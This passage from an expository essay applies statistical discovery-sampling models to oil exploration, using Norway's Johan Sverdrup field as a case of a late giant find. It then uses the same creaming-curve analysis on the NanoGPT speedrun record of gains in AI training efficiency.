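Other versions of the method relax its assumptions. Nair and Wang (1989), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation under a Successive Sampling Discovery Model*, used an algorithm that alternates between estimating the missing data and refitting the model. They had also developed a nonparametric version, which assumes no particular shape for the parent distribution. Kaufman explains that this version assigns probability only to field sizes that have already been found. This makes it a poor tool for studying late giants, because it rules out any field larger than the largest found so far.

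In *Nonparametric Inference Under Biased Sampling from a Finite Population*, Bickel, Nair and Wang (1992) estimated the contents of the pool directly, without assuming a parent distribution. They showed that the order of discovery is enough to estimate N without outside data, and applied the method to the North Sea.

Bayesian versions start with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about N before seeing the record. *Supplementary Derivations for Section 3* (Tarach, 2023) uses a Poisson prior, which is mathematically convenient but narrow. With a mean of 100, it puts about 95 per cent of its probability between 80 and 120. If the likelihood is flat, the result will stay close to the analyst's starting guess.

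### An estimate by hand

Another family of methods gives more weight to finds that companies could more easily have missed. If a field of a given size had a one-in-two chance of being found by now (its inclusion probability), each such field on record stands for two in the original pool. Adding up 1 divided by the inclusion probability for every find gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of N.

In a seismic survey, the probability of detecting a structure depends on geometry. The survey follows a grid of lines and detects a structure if at least one line crosses it, so larger structures are more likely to be detected. Kaufman describes a 1992 thesis by M. Y. Fan on a survey that had identified 94 structures in an offshore American basin. Fan estimated that the survey had missed about 16 others, most of them small.

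Drilling is harder to handle because a field's inclusion probability depends on the sizes of its competitors, and nobody knows the sizes of those still in the ground. In large pools, the exponential clocks approximate this probability well: a field of size x has been found by time t with probability 1 − exp(−x^β × t). Andreatta and Kaufman's "anchored" method obtains the remaining unknown, t, from one outside piece of information, such as a geologist's estimate of the total volume in the play.

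Suppose that β is 1, companies have found nine fields holding 250 million barrels, and geologists estimate the play's total at 306 million. The analyst tries different values of t until the weighted finds add up to that total. In one trial, a field of 10 million barrels has a one-in-two chance of having been found, and each doubling of size squares the chance that a field has been missed.

| Size (million barrels) | Found | Inclusion probability | Estimated number in the pool | Estimated number unfound |
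|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 255/256 | 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 2 | 15/16 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 3 | 3/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/2 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 9 | | 13.1 | 4.1 |

Multiplying each size by its estimated number gives 80.3 + 85.3 + 80 + 60, or about 306 million barrels. This total matches the anchor, so t needs no further adjustment. About four fields remain, almost certainly small, with about 56 million barrels between them.

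The result depends heavily on the anchor. If the geologists had said 414 million barrels, about a third more, the matching t would be half as large. The estimate of unfound fields would rise from four to eleven, and the expected number of unfound fields of size 80 would rise from 0.004 to 0.07. The method gives no estimate for sizes missing from the table, so, like the nonparametric likelihood, it cannot estimate how many record-breaking fields remain.

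Gordon's method, moment matching, needs no anchor because it derives the inclusion probabilities by comparing parts of the record. *Finite Population Sampling Methods for Oil and Gas Resource Estimation* (Kaufman, 1986) reports results for one group of fields in the Gulf of Mexico that seemed to depend on where the sample was split. In 1985, Barouch, Chow, Kaufman and Wright found that a solution is guaranteed if the early finds are larger on average than the whole record. The method may therefore have no solution for a record in which the finds do not get smaller.

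The anchored method did better on the North Sea, where its estimates were reasonably close to the maximum likelihood estimates that Smith and Ward published in 1981. This is not very surprising, because Bickel and colleagues showed that a good approximation to the maximum likelihood estimate has much the same form as a Horvitz-Thompson estimate. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence for the model because both methods assume size-biased sampling.

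The choice of method depends mostly on what else the analyst knows. Maximum likelihood with a lognormal parent suits a long record from a play where that shape is credible, and it is the only method here that can describe fields larger than any found so far. Anchoring suits a shorter record with a good independent estimate of the total. If the analyst has neither a credible shape nor a good estimate of the total, the methods that rely on discovery order alone still give an estimate, though probably an imprecise one.

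Epidemiologists make the same calculation when they survey hidden groups, such as drug users, through chains of referrals, because people with many contacts are more likely to enter the sample. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) starts with a guess at the make-up of the population, simulates the sampling to estimate how often each type of person gets in, and uses those frequencies to improve the guess. Three rounds are usually enough. An analyst could apply this method to oil fields too, but it requires N as an input.

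In its 1989 national assessment, the USGS instead showed its geologists curves fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the discoveries in each play, and asked them to judge the sizes of the rest. Kaufman objects that this used a discovery model as a visual aid and ignored its ability to predict. He also quotes the National Academy reviewers, who knew of only one test of the fitted curve, on a single play, before the USGS used it on about 250. Kaufman suggested giving geologists the model's projected decline curve and letting them amend it, which seems a better use of both the model and their judgment.

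### The dispute over the parent distribution

The lognormal assumption has been controversial for decades. In a lognormal distribution, medium-sized fields are the most common on a logarithmic scale, and very small and very large ones are both rare. The main alternative is a "J-shaped" distribution, such as the Pareto distribution (a power law), in which fields keep getting more numerous as size falls.

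Schuenemeyer and Drew grouped the fields in well-explored areas into size classes, each covering fields twice as large as the one below. Among the large fields, the number of fields changed by a roughly constant factor from one class to the next. They conjectured that the same pattern continues down to the smallest fields, and that small fields look scarce only because companies do not report them. *The Fractal Nature of Hydrocarbon Deposits, 1* likewise calls the lognormal distribution of field sizes a misconception caused by economic truncation.

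In 1989, Davis and Chang tested the idea by discarding the small fields of two mature regions, the Central Kansas Uplift and the Denver-Julesburg basin, and fitting both shapes to the medium and large ones. Kaufman reports that they found the Pareto "wildly optimistic" because it predicted far too many large fields. Schuenemeyer, Drew and two colleagues replied that Davis and Chang had ignored how exploration works. They pointed out that in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, the most common recorded field size had fallen as drilling continued, as one would expect if small fields had always been plentiful. Davis and Chang answered that the Permian Basin was a bad test because companies had opened deeper zones there while the shallow ones were running down, which is another example of the problem of mixed plays.

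Kaufman left the dispute open. The Lloydminster play comes closest to a decisive test, but the lognormal fails there at the extremes, where the two sides mainly disagree. A lognormal fit may also result from how geologists classify deposits. Kaufman cites a 1981 proof by Brown and Saunders that, under mild assumptions, sorting objects of any kind into ever finer categories produces a nearly lognormal distribution.

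We also can't infer the parent's shape directly from the discoveries. Sinding-Larsen and colleagues simulated exploration of parents with beta distributions, which can include many more small fields than a lognormal. Their simulations closely matched the history of the Gulf of Mexico shelf, yet lognormals approximated the finds at several stages of exploration.

Suppose two analysts agree that a pool began with about 100 fields larger than 10 million barrels and ten larger than 100 million. One assumes that field sizes follow a Pareto distribution, and the other assumes a lognormal distribution with 1,000 fields in the pool.

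| Size (million barrels) | Expected number of larger fields, Pareto | Expected number of larger fields, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

In the Pareto pool, each tenfold increase in size makes fields ten times rarer. In the lognormal pool, fields become 10 times rarer between 10 and 100 million barrels, 27 times rarer over the next tenfold increase, and 74 times rarer over the one after that. Between 10 and 100 million barrels, the two pools are too similar to tell apart with an ordinary discovery record. The largest unfound field could therefore be much bigger if the Pareto is right. How much this matters depends on β. If β is 0 and companies have found half the fields of every size, the expected number of unfound fields above a billion barrels is 0.5 in the Pareto pool and 0.19 in the lognormal one. If β is 1 and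 companies have found half the fields of 10 million barrels, that number is practically zero in both.

The choice of distribution shape also affects official totals. In *Comparison of two probability distributions used to model sizes of undiscovered oil*, Attanasi and Charpentier (2002) reworked the 1995 USGS assessment, replacing its truncated form of the Pareto with a truncated lognormal. They kept the number of undiscovered accumulations in each play the same. The estimate of undiscovered oil fell by 16 per cent and that of gas by 15 per cent, almost entirely because the lognormal gave fewer large fields. The maximum size in each play was also held fixed, so the comparison probably understates how much the choice of shape can change the estimated size of the largest field.

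The lognormal has better support in the middle of the range but not in the tail, so an analyst interested in giants should fit both shapes and report both answers.

### Ranking fields by size

Government agencies in Canada and the United States added a further step, based on a method by Lee and Wang, to their assessment systems, PETRIMES and GRASP. The analyst first estimates N and the parent distribution by maximum likelihood, then works out the likely size of the field at each rank in the play, from largest to smallest. Next, the analyst matches each discovered field to the rank it fits best. Suppose three finds of 100, 60 and 20 million barrels match ranks 1, 2 and 5. The fields at ranks 3 and 4 must then be undiscovered and between 20 and 60 million barrels in size.

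This makes the forecast much tighter, but mainly because it treats the matches as facts. Once the analyst gives rank 1 to a find, the forecast assumes that the largest field has been found. In the earlier five-field example of the sampling rule, the largest field was still unfound after two discoveries in nearly one play in five. An analyst who gave rank 1 to the larger of the two finds would put the chance of a larger field remaining at zero.

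*Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?* (Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith, 2016) shows that the ranking step is also inconsistent with the rest of the method. The systems use a discovery model to estimate N and the parent distribution, but drop that model's central assumption, size-biased sampling without replacement, when they rank the fields. Forecasts that keep the assumption differ substantially in both the number and the sizes of the fields left. Ranking also reduces the stated uncertainty about the total oil and gas in the play. It can exclude a late giant from the forecast, which is a serious fault for anyone trying to assess that possibility.

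### Signs of a bad fit

A computer will return a best estimate of N for almost any record, so the likelihood on either side of the peak is worth checking. If the likelihood barely falls as N increases above the estimate, the data are compatible with a far larger pool. The Bakken likelihood was this flat even with more than 9,000 wells, and few plays have more than a few dozen fields on record.

Analysts can also check how much the estimate depends on a single large field by adding an imaginary large find to the end of the record or leaving out a real one. In the earlier example, with two large finds followed by three small ones, a pool of eight fields was by far the best explanation. If the sixth find is large, that pool becomes impossible, because it had only two large fields. The best pool with the same proportions now has twelve fields, with a probability of 0.029, but a pool of 32 is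 only about three times less likely, so the estimate is now vague.

Refitting the model to the first third of the record, then the first half, and so on may show that the estimate of N drifts. Random error should push the estimate up about as often as down, so if it climbs at nearly every step, something is wrong with the record or the model. Companies may have moved into a new region, as they did in the Paris basin. Drift can also come from early size estimates that later grow, or from a falling reporting threshold.

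Artificial records help to separate these causes from weaknesses of the estimator. In a simple method described by Tarach, the analyst draws a size for each field, divides an exponential random number by that size raised to the power β, and sorts the fields by the result. *The Application of Successive Sampling Models for Hydrocarbon Resource Assessment* (1990) set up a test of this kind for three discovery models, with β at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and with a quarter, half or three quarters of the fields found. If the estimate drifts on artificial records too, the method needs more discoveries than the play has yet provided. If it drifts only on the real record, the analyst should recheck the play boundary and the size estimates.

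## Checking the forecast against late giant fields

Norway's continental shelf is a hard test of the sampling model because its public record goes back to 1966 and includes a giant field companies found long after the creaming curve had flattened.

Norskpetroleum.no's *Exploration activity* lists 1,308 wildcat wells on the Norwegian shelf, 859 of them in the North Sea. The North Sea curve climbs in large steps at Statfjord in 1974 and Troll in 1979, then levels off as finds shrink. It jumps again in 2010 at Johan Sverdrup. That field holds about 2.7 billion barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that combines oil and gas, which makes it the fifth or sixth largest on the shelf, depending on the ranking. It produces about a third of Norway's oil, according to Norskpetroleum.no's *Johan Sverdrup*. Since 2010 the curve has risen steadily but slowly.

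In 2025 companies made 21 discoveries with a preliminary total of 67 million standard cubic metres. At 6.29 barrels per cubic metre, that is about 420 million barrels, or an average of 20 million per discovery. Sverdrup is about 135 times that average.

The authorities estimate that 3.5 billion cubic metres, or about 22 billion barrels, are still undiscovered. The last column of the table divides that total among the three sea areas.

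| Sea area | Wildcat wells | Largest steps in the curve | Share of undiscovered resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | 859 | Statfjord 1974, Troll 1979, Johan Sverdrup 2010 | 18% |
| Norwegian Sea | 299 | Heidrun 1985, Ormen Lange 1997 | 21% |
| Barents Sea | 144 | Snøhvit 1984 | 61% |

The Norwegian Sea fits the textbook shape. Exploration began there in 1980, the giants came fairly early, and later finds have been much smaller.

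The Barents Sea is harder to interpret. The geoscience site Geo365 argued that after almost 40 years and more than 100 wells, companies have probably made the larger finds there, but that follows only if the wells have sampled most of the area's plays. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration*, part of its 2026 resource report, large parts of the area are still underexplored. Even in the relatively well-drilled Hammerfest Basin, companies have concentrated on Jurassic rocks and left deeper plays largely untested. Companies also have little reason to look for more gas because the only gas export plant is full.

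The directorate also warns against blaming geology alone for the small size of recent finds. After the oil price fell in 2014 and 2015, investors pressed companies to cut costs, and companies turned to low-risk prospects near existing platforms. A forecaster whose model assumes a constant size bias would mistake this change of strategy for depletion and underestimate what remains.

GEO ExPro's *Norwegian Continental Shelf not yet creaming* reports on a more optimistic conference speaker, who showed that the Norwegian curves are still rising. But a cumulative curve can never fall, so only its steepness matters.

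### How companies missed Johan Sverdrup

Sverdrup lies on the Utsira High, a large raised block of basement rock in the central North Sea. Norway licensed the area in its first licensing round, in 1965. The area then passed through many owners, who drilled many exploration wells (OE Digital, *Johan Sverdrup*, 2015).

Esso drilled one of them, 16/2-1, in 1967 on the far western part of the high. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's record, *16/2-1*, lists strong traces of oil in chalk that was too tight to produce from, and tar in cracks in the basement. In 1976 Norsk Hydro drilled 16/3-2, about 28 kilometres away. According to the Directorate's record, *16/3-2*, that well went through 31 metres of Late Jurassic sandstone, which held water and no trace of oil.

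Accounts of the near miss disagree about the well, the year and the distance. Lindberg, in *Discovering Johan Sverdrup*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, names the 1976 well and puts the miss at 600 metres. A Statoil executive quoted by Energy Voice dated it to 1967, put it at 200 metres, and said the well had found water-filled sand. The official records support Lindberg on the well but do not settle the distance. The water-filled sand is in the 1976 record, and nothing like it appears in the 1967 record.

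The 1976 well missed the oil by only 16 to 29 metres of depth. Norsk Hydro had drilled into the right kind of rock, but the top of the sandstone in the well was about 1,951 metres below sea level, and *The Discovery Process behind the Giant Johan Sverdrup Field* puts the field's boundary between oil and water at 1,922 to 1,935 metres.

A dry well in good sandstone looked like evidence that oil had never reached that side of the high. Lindberg writes that disappointing results made Jurassic prospects there look inadvisable for 32 years. But Ottesen, Selvikvåg and colleagues, in *Geology of the Johan Sverdrup field*, report traces of oil in both basement and sandstone in wells drilled between 1967 and 2006.

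Statoil, now called Equinor, took a licence covering part of the area in 2000 and drilled a dry well in 2001. By the end of 2006 it had handed back more than half of the licence. Meanwhile, it twice declined a smaller company's offer of a share in a neighbouring licence. That company, Lundin, found the Edvard Grieg field with its first well there in 2007. The field was easy to miss because the electrical and radiation measurements in the well suggested shale and water. Lundin recognised the reservoir because it had cut cores of the rock.

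The Edvard Grieg discovery proved that oil could migrate through the Utsira High, which made Sverdrup a high-probability prospect. Statoil and Lundin both applied for the relinquished acreage in 2008, and each received 40 per cent, with Lundin as operator. Lundin found oil there in 2010, and Statoil found oil next door in 2011, in the part of the old licence it had kept.

Statoil first put its find at 200 to 400 million barrels. When the two finds proved to be connected, the estimate for both together rose to as much as 1.2 billion (NewsInEnglish.no, *Statoil finds more oil in North Sea*, 2011). The 2015 development plan gave a range of 1.7 to 3.0 billion. A discovery record compiled too early would have listed two fairly large fields instead of one giant.

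### Three kinds of late large find

A late large find may be an unlikely draw, the correction of an error about a prospect, or the start of a new play, and each affects the next forecast differently.

In an unlikely draw, the field lies in a play that companies have explored for years. They had judged the field's size and chance of success about right but hadn't drilled it yet. The model allows for this, and the survival rule gives the probability. The find leaves one fewer giant in the ground, so the forecast for the next one should fall slightly. If such finds keep happening, the analyst has probably set β too high.

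In an error about a prospect, companies knew of the location but thought it small or unlikely to hold oil. They can leave a badly misjudged giant undrilled for as long as a minor field. The analyst then needs to know how many other prospects companies have rejected for the same reason.

Norway has checked such judgments for decades. *Exploration look-back analyses*, from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate (now the Norwegian Offshore Directorate), compares estimates made before drilling with the results. From 2007 to 2016, companies overestimated the size of oil finds by a factor of 1.4 on average and gas finds by 2.1. They also gave a size range for each prospect, and about 80 per cent of finds should have fallen within it, with 10 per cent above. In fact, 58 per cent of oil finds and 47 per cent of gas finds fell within the range, while 6 per cent of oil finds and 16 per cent of gas finds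 were above it.

On these figures, a prospect that turns out far larger than expected is fairly unusual, at least for oil. But the comparison covers only prospects that companies thought worth drilling and that contained something. It also leaves out finds that operators reported as a surprise, because there was no forecast to compare them with. The most important error here would be a giant field that every company rated too poorly to drill, and these statistics cannot include one.

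If a late giant field opens a new play, it comes from a pool that no one has sampled before. Lindberg (2019), in *Den som leter*, compares exploration to picking apples. The picker takes the big ones first and then smaller ones, but with a stepladder can reach new branches and find big apples again for a while. The analyst can keep the forecast for the old play but has to add a new pool with its own creaming curve, still in its steep early part.

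A new method can also create targets in an area companies thought they had finished with. The Frigg gas field, in one of the most thoroughly mapped parts of the shelf, closed more than 20 years ago. In 2025 Aker BP drilled long horizontal wells around it and found thin layers of oil, some of which had moved into the reservoir after gas production. One of these finds was the largest on the shelf that year.

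The directorate calls plays that geologists have not yet thought of "unknown unknowns" and says that existing tools cannot quantify them. It is more definite about unopened provinces, where the first wells have historically been more likely to make large discoveries.

### Which kind was Sverdrup?

The survival rule makes it hard to attribute Sverdrup's late discovery to chance. Suppose that by 2010 companies had found half of the North Sea fields of 100 million barrels. Sverdrup is 27 times as large. At β = 1, the probability that they would have missed it is (1/2)^27, or about one in 134 million. At β = 0.5, it is about one in 37, unlikely but quite possible. So either size mattered much less than the standard model assumes, or the model is wrong to treat Sverdrup as open to discovery on the same terms as other fields.

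Sverdrup's area also makes bad luck a weaker explanation for its late discovery than the belief that kept companies away. The field covers about 200 square kilometres, so 500 wells placed at random in a search area of 100,000 square kilometres would have a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

That belief was about migration, one of the five factors in a prospect's chance of success. For example, if a company puts migration at 10 per cent and the other four factors at 80 per cent each, the chance of success is about 4 per cent. If a nearby discovery raises the migration factor to 80 per cent, the chance rises to 33 per cent. The rock is the same, but the prospect's expected volume is now eight times as large.

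Sverdrup could also be counted as part of a new play. Geo365 describes a find beside the high, evidently Edvard Grieg, as the first of its type in that part of the North Sea. Its reservoir sandstone thins out sideways, while the neighbouring fields lie in conventional dome-like traps. On this view, Sverdrup was the second major find in a play only three years old, which is when the sampling model predicts giants.

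This seems better described as an error about a prospect than as a hidden play, because Norsk Hydro was already looking for Jurassic sandstone there in 1976 and found it. But the error put companies off a whole area, so it had much the same effect as a hidden play. The boundary between the two is blurred, and an analyst who classifies finds afterwards can be tempted to declare a new play whenever the old forecast fails. It is safer to write down the play's definition before the next well is drilled.

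The case also affects how to estimate the number of remaining errors. The same doubt had delayed the discovery of both Edvard Grieg and Sverdrup, so once the first find removed it, the second became likely. Misjudged giants may therefore come in clusters. How soon someone challenges a doubt depends partly on how many companies make their own judgments. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate worries in its *Resource report 2026* (2026) that many international companies have left the shelf and that too few geological ideas are now in competition.

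### Forecasting the next giant

A complete forecast needs a probability for each kind of late find. Suppose that over the next hundred finds, an unlikely draw has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a giant, a misjudged prospect 5 per cent and a new play 8 per cent. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.127

With these invented inputs, an analyst could calculate the sampling model's part correctly, report 0.1 per cent, and still be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

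Before Sverdrup was found, GEO ExPro's *Where Giants Roam* reported that recent exploration had produced many discoveries but few large ones, and that the directorate still expected large ones in areas that companies had not explored extensively. The directorate was right to expect a late giant, but Sverdrup was in an area they had already explored extensively. Its current advice is similar, though it now adds that well-known areas can still yield surprises.

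Lillestøl and Sinding-Larsen predicted the sizes of future finds in the mature part of the shelf, giving a probability for each possible size over several horizons. The follow-up, *Creaming*, uses nearly uninformative priors, so the discovery record determines the result. Because the bias toward finding larger fields fades in their model, the chance that a given find is a giant levels off above zero, and another giant becomes likely over a long enough horizon. The model does not cover plays outside the mature area.

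Where that chance settles makes a large difference. Companies made 229 discoveries in Norway between 2010 and 2024. If they made another 229, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of being a giant, the probability of at least one giant would be 20 per cent. With a 0.5 per cent chance, it would be 68 per cent.

A rough check needs no model. The directorate counts about 370 discoveries on the shelf from 2000 to 2025, and only one was as large as Sverdrup. If that rate continued, the next hundred finds would have a 24 per cent chance of including another. But this estimate rests on a single event, and across a 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate, the chance ranges from under 1 per cent to about 78 per cent.

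People in the industry have been more confident. Geo365 quotes Gro Haatvedt as expecting another North Sea field of at least 500 million barrels. She was Statoil's exploration chief for the Norwegian shelf when the company made its part of the discovery. The curve has grown moderately since 2010, with no sign of such a field yet.

### When the estimate of the whole pool moves

Estimates of a country's undiscovered oil can change greatly from one assessment to the next. Kaufman reports that the 1989 assessment of the United States put undiscovered oil about 33 per cent below the 1981 figure, and undiscovered gas about 41 per cent below. Some industry experts and state geologists disputed the new numbers and methods. In 1981 the assessors had averaged geologists' opinions on whole basins, while in 1989 the USGS assessed the onshore provinces play by play. Discoveries made in between would also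 have reduced the total, but such a large fall after a change of method is a reason to distrust the precision of both estimates.

Norway's estimate of its undiscovered resources has risen. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NPD sees optimism on Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2013), the directorate's central estimate that year was 2.98 billion cubic metres, 410 million more than in 2011. The estimate is now 3.5 billion, although companies have made more than 200 discoveries since 2013. The 2013 estimate left out a new area in the north-eastern Barents Sea, which may explain part of the later rise. Even so, finding oil does not always reduce the estimate of how much is left to find.

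Shale then made the American figures a poor guide to the country's potential oil production. Because shale oil does not lie in separate fields, a field-by-field model could be right about every remaining field and still miss most of the oil that companies later learned to extract. Smith estimates that the Bakken alone still held roughly four to six times as much recoverable oil as Sverdrup.

Shale fits the new-play category, but the main change was in the technology for getting oil out of the rock, and no single well revealed a giant field. A forecast based on past finds therefore depends on what people currently count as a find, and the analyst should say so.

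### How to back-test a forecast

Back-testing means pretending that it is an earlier date, making a forecast from what people knew then, and comparing it with what happened. For a discovery model the procedure could be:

1. Cut the record in half by number of wells or finds. Fix the play boundaries as geologists drew them at that date, and use the field sizes they believed then, corrected only by growth rates already known.
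2. Fit the model to the first half, preferably with two parent distributions and several values of β.
3. Simulate the second half several thousand times, with as many finds as companies really made.
4. Compare the median size of the real finds with the simulated medians, and check how many real finds fall within the forecast's 80 per cent range.
5. Compare the largest real find with the largest find in each simulation.
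6. List finds from outside the original plays separately, and count how many were giants.

The end of 1999 is a convenient place to split Norway's record, with roughly 580 wildcats before it and 730 after. The commercially viable discoveries from the second period hold close to 2 billion cubic metres, and Sverdrup accounts for about a fifth of that. Any score that treats Sverdrup as just one of 370 finds would barely reflect its size.

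Suppose a model forecasts 20 finds, each drawn independently from a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 million barrels and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the natural logarithm of size. The largest of the 20 then has a median of about 180 million barrels and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 430 million. If 19 finds turn out as expected and the last one holds 2.7 billion, the forecast of typical size passes, but the forecast of the largest find fails. Under the model, the chance that any of the 20 finds would be that large was about one in 2,300. The expected total was about 820 million barrels, while the actual total is about 3.5 billion.

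Each play provides only one result for testing a forecast of the largest find, so an analyst needs records from many plays. The largest find should exceed the forecast's 90th percentile in about one play in ten. The forecast's tail is too thin if this happens in three plays out of ten, and probably too fat if it never happens in fifty. The second check is necessary because a forecaster will rarely be surprised if they always predict a range of sizes too wide to be useful.

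The model also has to predict better than a simple baseline, such as the assumption that future finds will resemble those in the last quarter of the first half. In a mature play, that baseline would predict typical sizes reasonably well, so a model that only matches it adds little.

Back-tests are vulnerable to hindsight because the analyst already knows about Sverdrup and can choose the play boundaries or the value of β to fit it. Norway's reporting rules offer partial protection. Since 1998, operators have had to report their size estimates for each wildcat, along with the results, within six months of drilling. Analysts could likewise file a dated forecast of the largest remaining field, with a probability, before the next well is drilled.

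## Building a discovery record for AI training methods

To build a discovery record for AI, as for oil, the analyst has to set the pool's boundary, define a find, measure the size of each find and choose how to measure effort. AI has the advantage that anyone with enough computers can retest an old method.

The usual measure of size is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. A method that needs half the computation has a gain of 2. In theory gains multiply, so methods with gains of 2 and 3 should together give 6. A creaming curve needs sizes that add, as barrels of oil do, and taking the natural logarithm of each gain provides them: ln 2 + ln 3 = 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, which is ln 6. On this scale, a saving of 1 per cent has a size of about 0.01. If everyone trains on the same hardware, time saved is a reasonable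 substitute for computation saved.

### A contest with a public record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and train until the model's loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, according to the rules reproduced in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At 3.28, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is roughly 4 per cent. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute replication of the smallest, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

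Entrants may change nearly everything about the model and its training, but not the stream of text. This rule sets the boundary of the play, and it has already excluded a sizeable discovery. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, one entrant reached 2.77 minutes by splitting text into tokens differently. The organisers listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record. Its saving of about 7 per cent was larger than any of the next 69 official gains.

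A discovery in this record is a new best time. This measure is convenient but imperfect, because one submission can contain several ideas. The fifth record-setting submission, for example, combined four changes to the model. The record also has a reporting threshold, much like the one for small oil fields. Entrants have to show statistically that they still meet the target, so an improvement too small to distinguish from the noise between runs never enters the record.

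In April 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the first 77 records, from 36 contributors. Together, these records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by its idea's depth and origin.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of logarithmic gain (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | 55% |
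| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | 14% |

Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. If deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied the remaining factor of 1.5, they account for only about an eighth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The twelfth record cut the training time by 30 per cent, mostly because its author switched to a newly released library for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

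The record also starts late. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a model like GPT-2 has become 707 times faster since 2019 on fixed hardware. If so, developers had made training about 23 times faster before the contest began, which is nearly half of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Omitting that much is a concern, as it would be in an oil record that left out the first half of a play's reserves.

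### A plateau and two late jumps

The first 20 records brought the time down to 2.99 minutes, a logarithmic gain of 2.71, or 78 per cent of the total gain up to the 77th record. The average gain per record then fell about tenfold, from 0.143 to 0.013. In early 2026 this looked like a textbook creaming curve.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the record times since January 2025 and reports a run of 6.7 seconds, which would be the 93rd record. The table leaves out the time, about five seconds, that new timing rules and a software update added after the 21st record.

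| Records | Time at the end (seconds) | Logarithmic gain | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–20 | 179.5 | 2.71 | 0.143 |
| 21–46 | 132.2 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 47–77 | 86.1 | 0.43 | 0.014 |
| 78–91 | 67.6 | 0.24 | 0.017 |
| 92 | 39.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 93 | 6.7 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The last two gains are the largest in the contest's history. Together they equal about 163 times the average gain since the 20th record. The first 20 records now account for only 45 per cent of the total.

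Even before the jumps, the curve did not match the sampling model's prediction. After the sharp drop around the 20th record, the average gain stopped falling and rose slightly over the next 71 records.

How large the jumps look depends on how we measure size. In minutes saved, the contest still fits a creaming curve well, since the first 20 records saved 42 of the 45 minutes and the 93rd saved about half a minute. But people who train models care more about the ratio of old to new training time, because a method that cuts the cost of training to a sixth saves more money when the bill is larger. The logarithm of that ratio is therefore the better measure here, though it gives a lot of weight to tricks that matter only in very short runs.

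Plotting the records by date would also have misled an analyst. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the contributors, the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth. One reader commented that the contest had seemed saturated. Those months almost disappear if the records are plotted by number instead, because entrants set so few in that period.

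Brunborg's run is a good candidate for a late large find. Its gain is about 126 times the average of records 21 to 91, a ratio close to Johan Sverdrup's. Bad luck is as poor an explanation for its late discovery as for Johan Sverdrup's. If entrants had already found half of the ideas of that average size, then under the survival rule with β = 1, the probability that an idea 126 times larger was still unfound would be (1/2)^126, which is effectively zero.

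Brunborg's method fits better as a new play. The computers' ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. Brunborg used those processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a body of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table's text is about fifty times larger than the 0.73 billion tokens that the three-minute model trained on, so the hints cover passages that were probably not in the model's own training data. Arguably, this is a different contest from the one that Karpathy's baseline started.

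The 62nd record added a table of token pairs to the model and cut the time by 5 per cent, the largest gain in more than forty records. The 92nd included a much larger table of short sequences, so the earlier record foreshadowed it much as the Edvard Grieg oil field foreshadowed the larger Johan Sverdrup field. The 92nd also included at least five other changes, so its gain of 0.53 may be several moderate finds submitted together.

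### A record of adoption

The early part of the curve is steep mainly because entrants were catching up with existing research. METR found that only one of the first 20 records introduced an idea invented in the contest. The rest mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already published, such as newer ways of encoding a token's position.

A company that buys a map of known oil fields and connects them to its pipeline one by one will probably start with the biggest, so its output will grow more slowly as it works through the map. The slowdown reflects the order in which the company connects the fields and gives no information about fields that are not on the map. The speedrun's first 20 records are close to this case.

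The contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, is an extreme example of one record combining many discoveries. The baseline took 5.8 hours, and the next record took 29.3 minutes because the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, scaled up the methods from the smaller track. That submission accounts for about 93 per cent of the logarithmic gain over the track's first eight records. A curve drawn from those times would seem to show one giant field followed by much smaller ones, even though the giant combines more than a dozen earlier finds.

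An analyst studying discovery would do better to start around the 20th record, after which METR classed a third of the records as inventions. Deep ideas kept appearing among these later records. METR's examples include the 58th, a new attention mechanism, and the 62nd, the table of token pairs.

The size of a method's gain in the contest is also a poor guide to its importance elsewhere. The third record introduced Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training). METR classes it as a breakthrough, and developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Yet its gain in the speedrun was 0.23, only the seventh largest and smaller than the 0.36 from the second record, which tuned the learning rate and added a known position encoding.

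### What another 1 per cent costs

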